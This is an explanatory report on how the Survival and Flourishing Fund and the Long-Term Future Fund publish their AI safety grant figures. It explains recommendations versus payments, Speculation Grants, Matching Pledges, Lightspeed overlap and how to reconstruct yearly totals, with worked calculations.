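# What the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund Report About AI Safety Spending

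## The two funds and the records they publish

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) are grantmakers that have given much of their money to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. SFF has organised grant rounds since 2019, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. The LTFF pooled donations from 2017 until its closure in 2026 and made mostly small grants, many to individuals. SFF's broader stated concern is the survival and flourishing of sentient life, and the LTFF also funded work on pandemics and other threats to the long-term future.

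People who estimate yearly philanthropic spending on AI safety rely on these two funds because both publish recipients and amounts, while many private donors publish neither. Some of the amounts are what evaluators recommended that a donor give, others are what fund managers decided to grant, and very few come with the date the money arrived. To interpret the amounts correctly, readers need to know whose money it is and when each amount was recorded.

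### SFF and its Funders

The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) call it a "virtual fund". They collect applications, appoint people to evaluate them and publish the result, while someone else, whom SFF calls a Funder, supplies most of the money. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at Berkeley, set SFF up with Tallinn's support. It started with a 2019 grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Critch had co-founded, which had received the money from Tallinn. SFF has a donor-advised fund under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation legally owns the money, and the donor only advises on where it goes.

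Every recommendation from 2019 drew on that account. In 2020 SFF began listing Tallinn and a second Funder, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, as sources, and by 2021 most rows carried Tallinn's name. Others joined occasionally, such as the biotech founder Blake Borgeson and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute for a 2024 round on safeguards built into AI hardware. So for years SFF's record mostly showed Tallinn's giving through SFF.

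That stopped being true with the 2026 Main Round, in which SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million. The round has a second large Funder, Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, has $178,000 from Tallinn in that round, up to $493,000 more from him if it raises outside money, and $3,011,000 from Moskovitz. Treating "SFF" as shorthand for Tallinn would therefore misattribute most of this money.

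The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the organisation and the receiving charity in separate columns of its tables because an individual researcher can get a recommendation only with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes the grant and administers it for the project. SFF repeats this rule in its 2026 application guide. In 2025, for example, $258,000 for John Wentworth's research on the theory of AI alignment was to go to Lightcone Infrastructure, which also had its own row for a much larger amount. Adding up grants by receiving charity would therefore combine Wentworth's funding with Lightcone's own.

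### The LTFF and its donors

The LTFF was a pot of donated money, one of four funds within EA Funds. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) founded EA Funds in 2017 so that donors could let specialists choose who received their money. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.) EA Funds and CEA split in 2020 and later set 1 July 2025 as the date for merging again. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Caleb, Zach and Oscar, the heads of the two projects and CEA's chief of staff, explained that each fund could use its donations only for its own grants. Open Philanthropy was helping to pay EA Funds' running costs at the time, but not its grants.

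EA Funds had only two full-time employees despite an eight-figure turnover, and most of the people choosing grants were part-time contractors. In an earlier question-and-answer session, the Long-Term Future Fund listed five volunteer fund managers.

EA Funds reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totaling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 per grant. SFF's 2025 table lists $34.33 million in recommended funding across 88 rows, or roughly $390,000 per row, so SFF recommended about as much in a single round as the LTFF granted in total. The LTFF's managers looked for early and speculative projects that larger funders consider too small. The LTFF's records are more useful than SFF's for learning how many people got a start in AI safety, but less useful for learning how much money went into the field.

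The two funds are also not fully separate. Tallinn's 2021 recommendations through SFF include $675,000 and $1,417,000 for the LTFF, which was itself a grantmaker. Because of this regranting, the same dollars can appear in both funds' public records.

### How the S-Process works

SFF calls its evaluators Recommenders and its procedure the S-Process, with the S standing for "simulation". Each Recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curves normally slope down, because an applicant's first $50,000 tends to matter more than its tenth. The Funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders to show how much money to entrust to each, and software works out where the money would go. For example, suppose there are two Recommenders and three applicants, A, B and C, and the Funder's curves assign $80,000 to the first Recommender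 and $40,000 to the second. The first Recommender rates the first dollar to A at 10 and the first dollar to B at 5, with both values falling in a straight line to zero at $100,000, and sees no value in funding C. The second sees value only in C. The first $50,000 of the first Recommender's share goes to A, because until then the next dollar to A is worth more than 5. The remaining $30,000 is split into $10,000 for A and $20,000 for B, at which point the next dollar to either is worth 4. The second Recommender's $40,000 goes to C. The resulting table lists $60,000 for A, $20,000 for B and $40,000 for C.

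In a real round, the Recommenders also discuss one another's views and revise their curves before the last meeting. But even in the toy version, C gets a third of the money although one of the two evaluators thought it worthless. This is the most important feature for reading the tables, and SFF intends it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the system favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

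That year twelve Recommenders worked in three tracks. PIBBSS, an organisation that supports research on intelligent behaviour across natural and artificial systems, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, of which $1,002,000 came from the three members of the Freedom Track. The company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders publicly disowned it. In 2025 SFF added a simulated evaluator that averages everybody's curves, but it accounted for only $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. A large SFF recommendation is therefore good evidence that somebody on the panel was keen, but rather weak evidence that the panel agreed.

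### Why a recommendation is not a payment

The S-Process produces advice to a Funder. The 2025 announcement warns that some recommendations may never become grants, for instance if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to arrange. Funders may also make grants that the process did not endorse, so the tables can understate spending as well as overstate it. SFF also publishes some recommendations that no Funder has taken up. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) suggests amounts for other donors to give beyond the level that Tallinn was funding. Adding those amounts to the main table would count unfunded recommendations as grants.

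The figures in the main table are firmer than the word "advice" might suggest. In 2025 Tallinn could adjust them at the end to reach the final intended amounts, so they are better understood as a Funder's stated intentions than as a panel's wishes.

Between the intention and its effect, a grant goes through four stages:

1. **Recommended:** evaluators or fund managers settle on a sum.
2. **Agreed:** the giver accepts it, checks that the recipient can legally take the money, and commits to paying.
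3. **Paid:** the money reaches the recipient, or the charity that receives it on the recipient's behalf.
4. **Spent:** the recipient uses it for salaries, computing or rent, perhaps over several years.

The gaps between these stages can be long enough to move a grant from one year's total to another's. SFF planned to announce its 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement by the end of November 2026, and to distribute the money by the end of March 2027. At the LTFF, managers recommended grants and the parent charity then did legal and financial checks. Those checks stopped for two months while EA Funds was preparing to rejoin CEA. Caleb and colleagues told applicants that successful ones would get no money until after 1 August 2025, regardless of when the managers made their decisions.

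SFF also has two kinds of grant that don't follow the usual order. A Speculation Grant is an early payment that a trusted person, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, can approve before the round ends. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, and more than 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. SFF normally deducts it from the final recommendation, so adding the two counts the same money twice. With a Matching Pledge, which SFF introduced in 2025, the Funder instead pays only as the recipient raises outside money by a deadline.

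The PIBBSS row lists $1,014,000, made up of a $20,000 Speculation Grant and a $994,000 Matching Pledge. Tallinn would pay the pledge dollar for dollar against outside donations received by 30 June 2026. The announcement does not show whether PIBBSS ultimately received $20,000, the full sum or something in between.

### What each record captures

| Record | Publisher | What the amounts are |
|---|---|---|
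| Round announcement | SFF, after a round | Recommended amounts, with notes on early payments and matching conditions |
| Running table | SFF, on its home page | Recommended amounts, with some later corrections |
| Payout report | LTFF | Fund managers' decisions over a stated period, often with reasons |
| Grants database | EA Funds | Individual public grants, without those that grantees asked to keep private |
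| Outside classification | Independent writers | A fund's own amounts under cause headings |
| Compilation | Independent writers | Several funders' amounts in one total |

None of these follows a grant to the last stage. What a recipient spent, and when, is a matter for the recipient's own accounts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's wording also doesn't reliably show whether money has been paid. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total "distributed" for each round up to the first half of 2023, and a total "expected to be distributed" for later rounds. Even the older totals may include money that hadn't been paid, since the entry for the last quarter of 2019 lists $2.01 million as distributed but describes only "most" of the decisions as final. The later phrase is probably a more careful name for the same kind of figure.

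A round's total can also differ from the output of the S-Process because the two cover different grants. At Tallinn's request, the announcement for the second half of 2023 included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. Since 2024, SFF has also had an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications. Its grants, such as $600,000 for the research group Epoch AI, have their own rows in the running table and are not included in a sum of the S-Process rounds.

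The running table also changes after grants are announced. The 2025 announcement lists $100,000 for the Open Memetics Institute, through a charity called Sentinel Research. The running table lists the same amount and charity under Epistemic Garden, presumably the same project renamed. A program that matches the two lists by name would find one grant missing and one extra.

The LTFF's payout reports explain grants in more detail than a database row has room for. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) explained a repeat grant to Ought, an AI alignment nonprofit, partly as a way to make it less dependent on the two funders that supplied almost all its money. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager refers readers to both the reports and the database for an account of what the fund achieved.

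Outside classifications count money at the same stage of funding as their source, even when their wording makes that unclear. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) describes SFF as "allocating" $34.33 million, about $29 million of it to AI. The $34.33 million is the recommended total from the announcement, including Matching Pledges, so the $29 million is also a recommended amount.

Together, these records cover only a modest part of the field's money. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, runs on a $36 million grant. That grant is larger than either the $34.92 million SFF expected to distribute in its 2025 round or the total the LTFF gave in nine years. The two smaller funds still belong in a yearly estimate because they list many recipients that a count of the biggest grants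 would miss, and because until 2026 most of their money came from people other than Coefficient Giving's main backer.

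## Yearly totals from SFF's round announcements

SFF announces a total for each grant round, so getting a yearly figure means adding up the rounds. From 2020 to 2023 it ran two rounds a year, labelled H1 and H2 for the two halves. Since 2024 it has run one main round a year, with smaller rounds on special subjects in some years. The table lists SFF's announced totals, in millions of dollars, beside its advance estimate for each round.

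| Round | Advance estimate | Announced total | SFF's term for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | 1–2 | 2.01 | Distributed |
| 2020-H1 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 | Distributed |
| 2020-H2 | 2.5–3 | 3.625 | Distributed |
| 2021-H1 | 9–10 | 9.756 | Distributed |
| 2021-H2 | 8–12 | 9.609 | Distributed |
| 2022-H1 | 5–10 | 8.063 | Distributed |
| 2022-H2 | 8 | 10 | Distributed |
| 2023-H1 | 10 | 21 | Distributed |
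| 2023-H2 | 9–21 | 21.29, including 9.62 from Lightspeed Grants | Expected to be distributed |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 | Expected to be distributed |
| 2024 hardware round | 1–4 | 4.1 | Expected to be distributed |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 | Expected to be distributed |
| 2026 Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 | Expected to be distributed |

SFF's rounds total $2.01 million for 2019, $5.45 million for 2020, $19.37 million for 2021, $18.06 million for 2022, $42.29 million for 2023, $23.96 million for 2024 and $34.92 million for 2025, or $146.05 million over the seven years. Some of these totals depend on what one includes, which changes the 2023 figure by almost $10 million and the 2024 figure by almost $17 million.

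### What the totals count

The 2023 sum combines amounts that SFF labels in two ways, but both labels probably refer to the same kind of money. In SFF's running table of recommendations, the rows for the two 2021 rounds add up to exactly $9,756,000 and $9,609,000, the totals SFF announced as "distributed". If SFF had added up bank transfers instead, the totals would probably differ, because at least one of the 53 recommended grants would have shrunk or fallen through.

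SFF breaks down its totals for the later rounds. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) divides the $19.86 million into $19.01 million of recommendations and $0.85 million already distributed as Speculation Grants beyond what the Recommenders finally endorsed. The 2025 total likewise consists of $34.33 million of recommendations and $0.59 million of these additional Speculation Grants.

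SFF announced $2.01 million for 2019, but the rows for the last quarter of that year in its running table add up to only $0.92 million. The table also lists $0.88 million of recommendations from a third-quarter round, which has no total on SFF's announcements page. Together the two quarters make $1.80 million, so the announced total may well cover both, though SFF doesn't explain the difference. If the total does cover both, adding the third quarter to it would count that round twice and give $2.89 million for the year.

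### Why SFF's estimates are a poor substitute for results

SFF's advance estimates have usually been too low to serve as a figure for the current year before the results are out. Of the thirteen rounds in the table, most came in above their estimated range and none came in below it. The 2021 rounds and the first 2022 round landed inside their ranges, but the first 2023 round was more than twice its estimate. The midpoint of the 2025 estimate was $15 million, and the result was $34.92 million.

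The S-Process makes this kind of overshoot easy because the estimate doesn't cap what the Funder can entrust to the Recommenders. In 2025 most of the overshoot came from the Freedom Track, which SFF set up to look for ways of keeping AI from concentrating authority. SFF expected the track's three Recommenders to recommend $2–4 million, but they recommended $13.99 million. The six Main Track Recommenders also exceeded their range of $6–12 million, recommending $14.97 million, while the Fairness Track stayed slightly under its range.

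The extra Freedom Track money did not shift funding towards projects about freedom. Only $1.11 million of the year's recommendations went to applicants who had flagged only that track, while $18.91 million went to applicants who had flagged neither special track. SFF explains that Recommenders crossed the track boundaries so often that the distinctions lost much of their meaning. A track's budget therefore did not predict how much its Recommenders would give, and did not predict very well what they would fund.

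### Lightspeed Grants and the 2023 total

Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time as SFF's second 2023 round, with different Recommenders but with Tallinn as the largest Funder of both. Many applicants applied to both programmes. To avoid funding the same applicant twice by accident, SFF set its own amounts after Lightspeed had decided, using Lightspeed's amounts as an input. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) breaks down the combined total as follows:

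- $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants
- $9.16 million recommended by SFF's own round
- $2.51 million that had gone out earlier, beyond what the S-Process recommended

The last item consists of Speculation Grants and a $1 million gift that Tallinn made on his own, before the round ended, to physicist Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The S-Process later recommended $223,000 for the group, and SFF's running table lists that smaller amount.

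Without Lightspeed, the second 2023 round comes to $11.67 million and the whole year to $32.67 million. If an estimate lists Lightspeed as a separate funder, using $32.67 million avoids counting Lightspeed's $9.62 million twice. The total that reached the field through either programme is $42.29 million. Lightspeed funded people who would not have appeared in SFF's usual table. For example, it gave $10,600 for a person learning to do alignment research and $2,400 for a survey on communicating the risks of AI.

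Subtracting Lightspeed makes SFF's giving appear to fall by nearly half between the first and second halves of 2023. SFF would probably have recommended more if Lightspeed hadn't already funded some of the same applicants, so the drop doesn't show that Tallinn was losing interest.

The running table's rows for the second 2023 round add up to $11.16 million, which matches neither the total with Lightspeed nor the total without it, because SFF carried over only part of the Lightspeed money. For instance, the table lists $58,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which is $12,000 from SFF plus the $46,000 second instalment of a $231,500 Lightspeed grant. The first instalment of $185,500 is missing. Many of the individuals and small projects that only Lightspeed funded have no row. The round announcement is therefore the better source for 2023.

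### The 2024 hardware round

In 2024 SFF ran a separate round to bring flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) closer to working hardware. FlexHEGs are safeguards built into AI chips that could let outsiders check or limit how the chips are used. Recommendations totaled $4.1 million, slightly above the top of SFF's estimated range.

This round had three Funders. Tallinn gave $2.70 million, about two thirds of the total, so only that share should count as his own giving. The Future of Life Institute's grants add up to exactly $1 million and Blake Borgeson's to exactly $400,000, which suggests that both had fixed budgets. Tallinn's money went to companies such as Amodo Design and TamperSec, and the institute's went to universities and nonprofits. Borgeson contributed to every grant.

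The round's total also leaves out $900,000 of Tallinn's money that SFF's Initiative Committee gave that year for prototypes of flexHEGs. Roughly $5 million is a better figure for SFF's support of the technology in 2024.

### SFF's own yearly series

SFF has also published totals by year, and they differ from the sums above. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, a page on a reference site that covers AI safety funders, includes a copy of SFF's homepage from 27 February 2026. SFF said there that it had "organized" about $152 million, and it broke down that total by year from 2019 to 2025. Granted AI's *Survival and Flourishing Fund AI Safety Grant*, a listing for grant seekers, repeats the total but has no breakdown to check against SFF's.

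The next table compares SFF's series with two totals from its announcements, in millions of dollars. The last column leaves out Lightspeed Grants and adds the Initiative Committee's grants.

| Year | All announced rounds | SFF's homepage series | Rounds without Lightspeed, plus Initiative Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.01 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 2020 | 5.45 | 5 | 5.45 |
| 2021 | 19.37 | 20 | 19.37 |
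| 2022 | 18.06 | 16 | 18.06 |
| 2023 | 42.29 | 33 | 32.67 |
| 2024 | 23.96 | 41 | 40.57 |
| 2025 | 34.92 | 35 | 34.92 |
| Total | 146.05 | 152 | 153.04 |

The seven-year totals in the first two columns differ by only about $6 million, but single years differ by much more. SFF's series is about $9 million lower for 2023 and $17 million higher for 2024.

SFF's 2024 total of $41 million almost certainly includes grants from its Initiative Committee, although SFF doesn't say so. The committee consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters. SFF's running table lists 28 committee grants for 2024, worth $16.61 million. Adding the main and hardware rounds brings the year to $40.57 million, which rounds to SFF's total. The committee's largest grant was $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Lightcone Infrastructure got $1.72 million for general support, and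 the nonprofit behind the messaging app Signal got $1 million.

SFF's series seems to leave out the Lightspeed money altogether, since the 2023 rounds total $32.67 million without it and SFF's figure is $33 million. Counting that money in 2024 instead of 2023 wouldn't explain the 2024 gap, because it would raise that year's rounds to only $33.58 million, still more than $7 million short.

SFF's rounded totals suggest which amounts it added up. If it had used the $19.01 million recommended in the 2024 main round instead of the $19.86 million it expected to be distributed, the 2024 total would have rounded to $40 million, not $41 million. The 2025 total would likewise have rounded to $34 million, not $35 million. SFF also appears to have counted as separate grants two identical rows, each listing $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros to build flexHEG prototypes. Dropping one would lower the 2024 total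 to $40.47 million, which rounds to $40 million.

The 2022 figure remains unexplained. SFF announced $18.06 million for that year's two rounds and later put 16 on its homepage. Grants that fell through could account for the gap, but the rows still listed for 2022 add up to $18.22 million, so SFF hasn't removed $2 million of cancelled grants from the running table. Nor can money moved from 2022 into 2021 explain all of it. SFF's figure for 2021 is only about $0.6 million higher than the announced rounds, and rounding could account for most of that if SFF rounded each half of the year to $10 million before adding. (The same method would have given 6 for 2020, where SFF has 5, so even this is a guess.)

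The choice of series matters most when describing a trend. In the announced rounds, SFF's giving fell by 43% in 2024 and rose by 46% in 2025, but in SFF's own series it rose by about a quarter in 2024 and fell by about 15% in 2025. The last column of the table is the most useful of the three for a yearly estimate, because each part can be traced to a published grant or announcement and Lightspeed can be listed separately.

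The 2024 and 2025 totals may not be comparable. SFF's running table lists no Initiative Committee grants for 2025 or 2026. The committee may have made none, or SFF may not have listed them yet, since it warns that the table can omit recent recommendations. The figure of 35 for 2025 includes no grants outside the main round. If the committee did give several million dollars that year, the apparent decline from 2024 would shrink or disappear.

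Longterm Wiki's summary also shows how figures can sound more certain once people copy them. SFF wrote that it had organised about $152 million, while the summary has SFF distributing "over $152 million". The 2025 part of that total includes $9.71 million in Matching Pledges, so the $152 million is best labelled as expected, with an unknown part of it paid.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million over four rounds in 2026. It expected to distribute $14–28 million in the Main Round and $2–4 million in each of three theme rounds. The Main Round's results were due in September, with payment by the end of the year.

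The Main Round alone came to $63.64 million, more than one and a half times the top of the planned range for all four rounds. Most of the difference is money from Dustin Moskovitz; when SFF made the plan, it had named only Tallinn as the Funder. SFF's 115 rows for the round include $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. Moskovitz contributed to 70 of them, always alongside Tallinn but sometimes in a very different amount. For example, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, is listed with $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz.

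The rows add up to $63.14 million, half a million less than the announced total. The gap probably comes from Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendations, as in the two previous years.

SFF's total grew by 82%, but the amount from Tallinn, its main Funder, was almost the same as the $34.33 million SFF recommended from him in 2025. The conditional part, Matching Pledges, was $9.00 million, compared with $9.71 million the year before. Tallinn's share alone exceeded $28 million, the upper end of SFF's estimate for the whole Main Round.

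The increase is harder to interpret in an estimate of the whole field, because Moskovitz's $29 million is new money for the field only if he wouldn't otherwise have given it through Coefficient Giving. SFF's tables don't show whether he would have. The running table does list the two Funders' amounts separately, so a compiler can keep them on separate lines.

The 2026 total is also incomplete because SFF had published no theme-round results by mid-November. If those rounds stay within their estimates, they will add $6–12 million and bring the year to roughly $70–76 million, though SFF may pay some of that in early 2027.

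Outside the rounds, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's software and operations, is offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI labs would check one another for security risks before a model's release. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for the prize and up to another $5 million to match other funders. The $63.64 million doesn't include any of this money, which would belong in a yearly total of payments only once somebody wins the prize.

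## From SFF recommendation to payment

For most recipients, SFF's tables list a recommended amount and, in parentheses, a Speculation Grant. SFF intends the recipient to get whichever is larger, not the sum. Since 2025, part of the recommended amount can be a conditional Matching Pledge.

### Early grants and final recommendations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the rule as a formula. If a recipient has already received $Y and is recommended for $Z in the round, SFF recommends a further max(0, Z − Y) once the round closes. The total is then the larger of Y and Z.

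In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had a recommendation of $289,000 and a Speculation Grant of $433,911. Under the formula, the center receives nothing further but keeps the $433,911, which is $144,911 more than the S-Process recommendation. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, had the same recommendation but a Speculation Grant of $95,000. It should end up with $289,000, of which $194,000 was still to come. Adding the two amounts in each row would overstate the totals as $722,911 for the center and $384,000 for MATS.

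SFF doesn't recover the extra money later. The deduction lapses when the round closes, so the center's next recommendation isn't reduced by $144,911.

About 40 people, whom SFF calls Speculators, can approve these early grants. Their combined budget is around $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. This budget is an entry in SFF's spreadsheet that limits how much of Tallinn's money they can recommend, so it should not be included in an estimate of spending. The Speculation Grants in the 2025 table total $7.67 million.

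After each round, SFF adjusts the Speculators' budgets according to how the Recommenders valued their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant. Under the S-Process, that grant later counts as worth $33,000 spent as well as the round's best dollar. The money Tallinn has set aside for these adjustments is enough to triple that amount, so SFF adds $99,000 to the Speculator's remaining $150,000, for a new budget of $249,000. This gives Speculators a reason to guess what the Recommenders will like, although they are free to fund projects the Recommenders will probably rate poorly.

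### Rows that include Lightspeed money

For the second 2023 round, the table also lists money from Lightspeed Grants, so the larger-of-two rule is not enough. Lightspeed split its grants into two instalments. When a Speculation Grant replaced other money in a row marked with a paragraph sign (¶), it replaced SFF's recommendation and Lightspeed's second instalment, so the recipient gets the Speculation Grant plus Lightspeed's first instalment.

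The rows for Orthogonal and SERI MATS show how far off a simple sum can be. Orthogonal is an AI alignment research group, and SERI MATS is the earlier name of the MATS training programme.

| | Orthogonal | SERI MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, both instalments | $493,000 | $297,818 |
| Lightspeed, first instalment only | $438,000 | $0 |
| SFF recommendation | $0 | $48,000 |
| Speculation Grant | $275,000 | $885,000 |
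| Sum of both programmes' recommendations | $493,000 | $345,818 |
| The same sum plus the Speculation Grant | $768,000 | $1,230,818 |
| **Amount SFF intended** | **$713,000** | **$885,000** |

Taking the larger of the combined recommendations and the Speculation Grant happens to give the right figure for SERI MATS, because its first Lightspeed instalment was zero. For Orthogonal, the same method gives $493,000, which is $220,000 too low.

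The row for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has a different complication, because it includes $769,000 from a second Funder that round, the Future of Life Institute. The centre's $577,000 Speculation Grant replaced only the $60,000 that SFF had recommended from Tallinn. The centre should therefore have received $1,572,500, including $226,500 from Lightspeed, all of it in the first instalment. Comparing the Speculation Grant with the whole row would have made it look as if the recommendations already covered the grant.

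### Money above the recommendations

SFF publishes a single figure per round for the money paid beyond the recommendations. Applying these rules to the rows reproduces that figure in all three rounds, which is fairly good evidence that the rules are right.

| Round | Excess, $ million | Rows | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-H2 | 2.51 | 8 | MIT, $777,000; SERI MATS, $539,182; Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $517,000 |
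| 2024 | 0.85 | 7 | A laboratory at the Australian National University, $448,000; Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, $207,000 |
| 2025 | 0.59 | 7 | Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, $150,000; Center for AI Safety, $144,911; Secure AI Project, $137,000 |

The MIT row records Tallinn's own $1 million gift, not a Speculation Grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund treated the gift as replacing its $223,000 recommendation, so only the remaining $777,000 counts as excess. Without the MIT row, the 2023-H2 excess was $1.73 million.

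As a share of the money SFF expected to go out, the excess fell from 12% in 2023-H2 to 4% in 2024 and 2% in 2025. A few grants account for most of the excess, so it wouldn't be safe to infer that Speculators had become better at predicting the Recommenders.

In two consecutive years, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received more than the Recommenders endorsed. The excess belongs in a yearly total with the rest of the round, because it is one of the few amounts that SFF describes as already distributed.

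### How much of the 2025 round was certain

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided the 2025 round by what had happened to the money when it announced the results.

| Part of the round | $ million | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard grants | 18.42 | Pending |
| Speculation Grants within the recommendations | 6.15 | Paid |
| Speculation Grants awarded but not yet sent | 0.05 | Pending |
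| Matching Pledges | 8.83 | Conditional |
| Matching Pledges first awarded as Speculation Grants | 0.88 | Conditional |
| Speculation Grants above the recommendations | 0.59 | Paid |
| **Total** | **34.92** | |

Only $6.74 million, or 19% of the total, had reached recipients by then. The comparable share for the 2024 round was 24%, or $4.84 million of $19.86 million.

The two conditional lines add up to $9.71 million of the round's $34.92 million. The round would have paid out about $25.2 million if no recipient had met its matching conditions, and all $34.92 million if every recipient had met them in full. Both figures assume that Tallinn completes every standard grant.

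The $0.88 million line is easy to miss because SFF includes it in the Speculation Grant amounts, not in its separate list of 29 Matching Pledges, which total $8.83 million. The Speculation Grants total $7.67 million. Subtracting the $0.59 million excess leaves $7.08 million, which is the sum of the $6.15 million, $0.05 million and $0.88 million lines. So some of the 2025 Speculation Grants were conditional on outside donations, and counting every Speculation Grant in that table as paid overstates the paid amount by $0.93 million.

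### How Matching Pledges work

*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) described the pledges as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". Applicants who opt in specify a matching rate, a deadline, a target for outside donations and a baseline amount they want as a standard grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains how these choices divide a recommendation. The first part, up to the baseline, is a standard grant. The next part is a Matching Pledge, up to the donation target multiplied by the matching rate. Anything above that is also a standard grant. For example, if an applicant asks for a baseline of $35,000 and wants $50,000 of donations matched at 2x, a recommendation of $100,000 becomes a $35,000 standard grant and a $65,000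 pledge. A recommendation of $250,000 becomes $150,000 in standard grants and a $100,000 pledge.

Subtracting the pledge from the recommendation in the table normally gives the amount that doesn't depend on fundraising. Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 recommendation of $1,311,000 includes a $500,000 pledge, so $811,000 was unconditional.

The matching rate is the number of dollars the Funder adds for each outside dollar, and can range from 0.25x to 4x. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation, has a $696,000 pledge at 0.25x, so it needed $2,784,000 in outside donations to claim the full amount. The Flourishing Future Foundation has a $270,000 pledge at 3x and needed only $90,000. Of the 29 listed pledges, 22 have a rate of 1x.

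Applicants have reason to accept a low matching rate because the S-Process favours pledges that bring in more outside money. The software first calculates what each applicant would get without matching and how much the Recommenders value that funding. It then calculates the value of the same funding plus the outside donations the pledge is expected to attract. If the first value is 100 and the second is 130, the software multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant by 1.3 and recalculates the grants. A recommendation that includes a pledge may therefore be larger than the plain grant the same Recommenders would have supported.

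Recipients can claim part of a pledge without raising the full target, but SFF sets a minimum of $10,000 in matching funds per quarter, which matters for the smallest pledges. Modeling Cooperation, which builds tools for studying competition between AI developers, told donors that it had to raise at least $10,000 to unlock any of its $26,000 pledge.

The list also shows how much outside money the recipients needed by each deadline:

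| Deadline | Pledges | Amount pledged, $ million | Outside donations needed, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 4 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 31 March 2026 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.58 |
| 30 June 2026 | 7 | 2.40 | 2.22 |
| 30 September 2026 | 11 | 2.55 | 6.86 |
| **Total** | **29** | **8.83** | **15.44** |

The four pledges at 0.25x account for $9.09 million of the donations needed but only $2.27 million of the matching money. Those donations shouldn't be added to SFF's total, since the money comes from other donors.

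Recipients can claim matching money only after the quarter in which the donations arrived, and SFF must then verify the donations. Almost none of the $9.71 million could therefore have reached recipients in 2025. Most of it belongs under 2026 in a total of payments by calendar year, though some claims from the September deadline could be paid in 2027.

### Which pledges recipients met

All the deadlines have passed, but there is little public evidence of the results. The clearest evidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit that had the largest pledge. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 in direct donations and a full match of about $1.6 million from SFF.

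SFF's list shows a pledge of only $1,392,000 for MIRI. The rest of the match is probably MIRI's $215,000 Speculation Grant, which would bring the total to $1,607,000. One of the fundraiser totals in MIRI's post, $3,409,437, supports this because it is exactly $1,607,000 more than MIRI's direct donations. If the Speculation Grant was part of the match, it was one of the early grants that SFF had made conditional on matching.

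MIRI may have met the condition only narrowly. Its first count of donations, in January, was just over $1.6 million, and $582,427 arrived on 31 December alone. The final count includes some money that MIRI received in early 2026 but assigned to December in its accounts. SFF's rules require the recipient to have the money before the deadline, so that money probably didn't count towards the match.

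AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects for newcomers, announced before its March deadline that up to $50,000 of matching was still available. The matching pledge was $110,000, so it had apparently secured at least $60,000.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, needed $2,876,000 in outside donations to claim all of SFF's $719,000 pledge, which matched donations at 0.25x. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. SFF counts foundation grants as outside donations if the money arrives after SFF announces the pledge, even if the foundation promised it earlier. A full match is likely because less than a tenth of FAR.AI's commitments would have been enough. However, the commitments don't show that the money arrived, and FAR.AI could have excluded some of its regular donors from the match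 when it applied.

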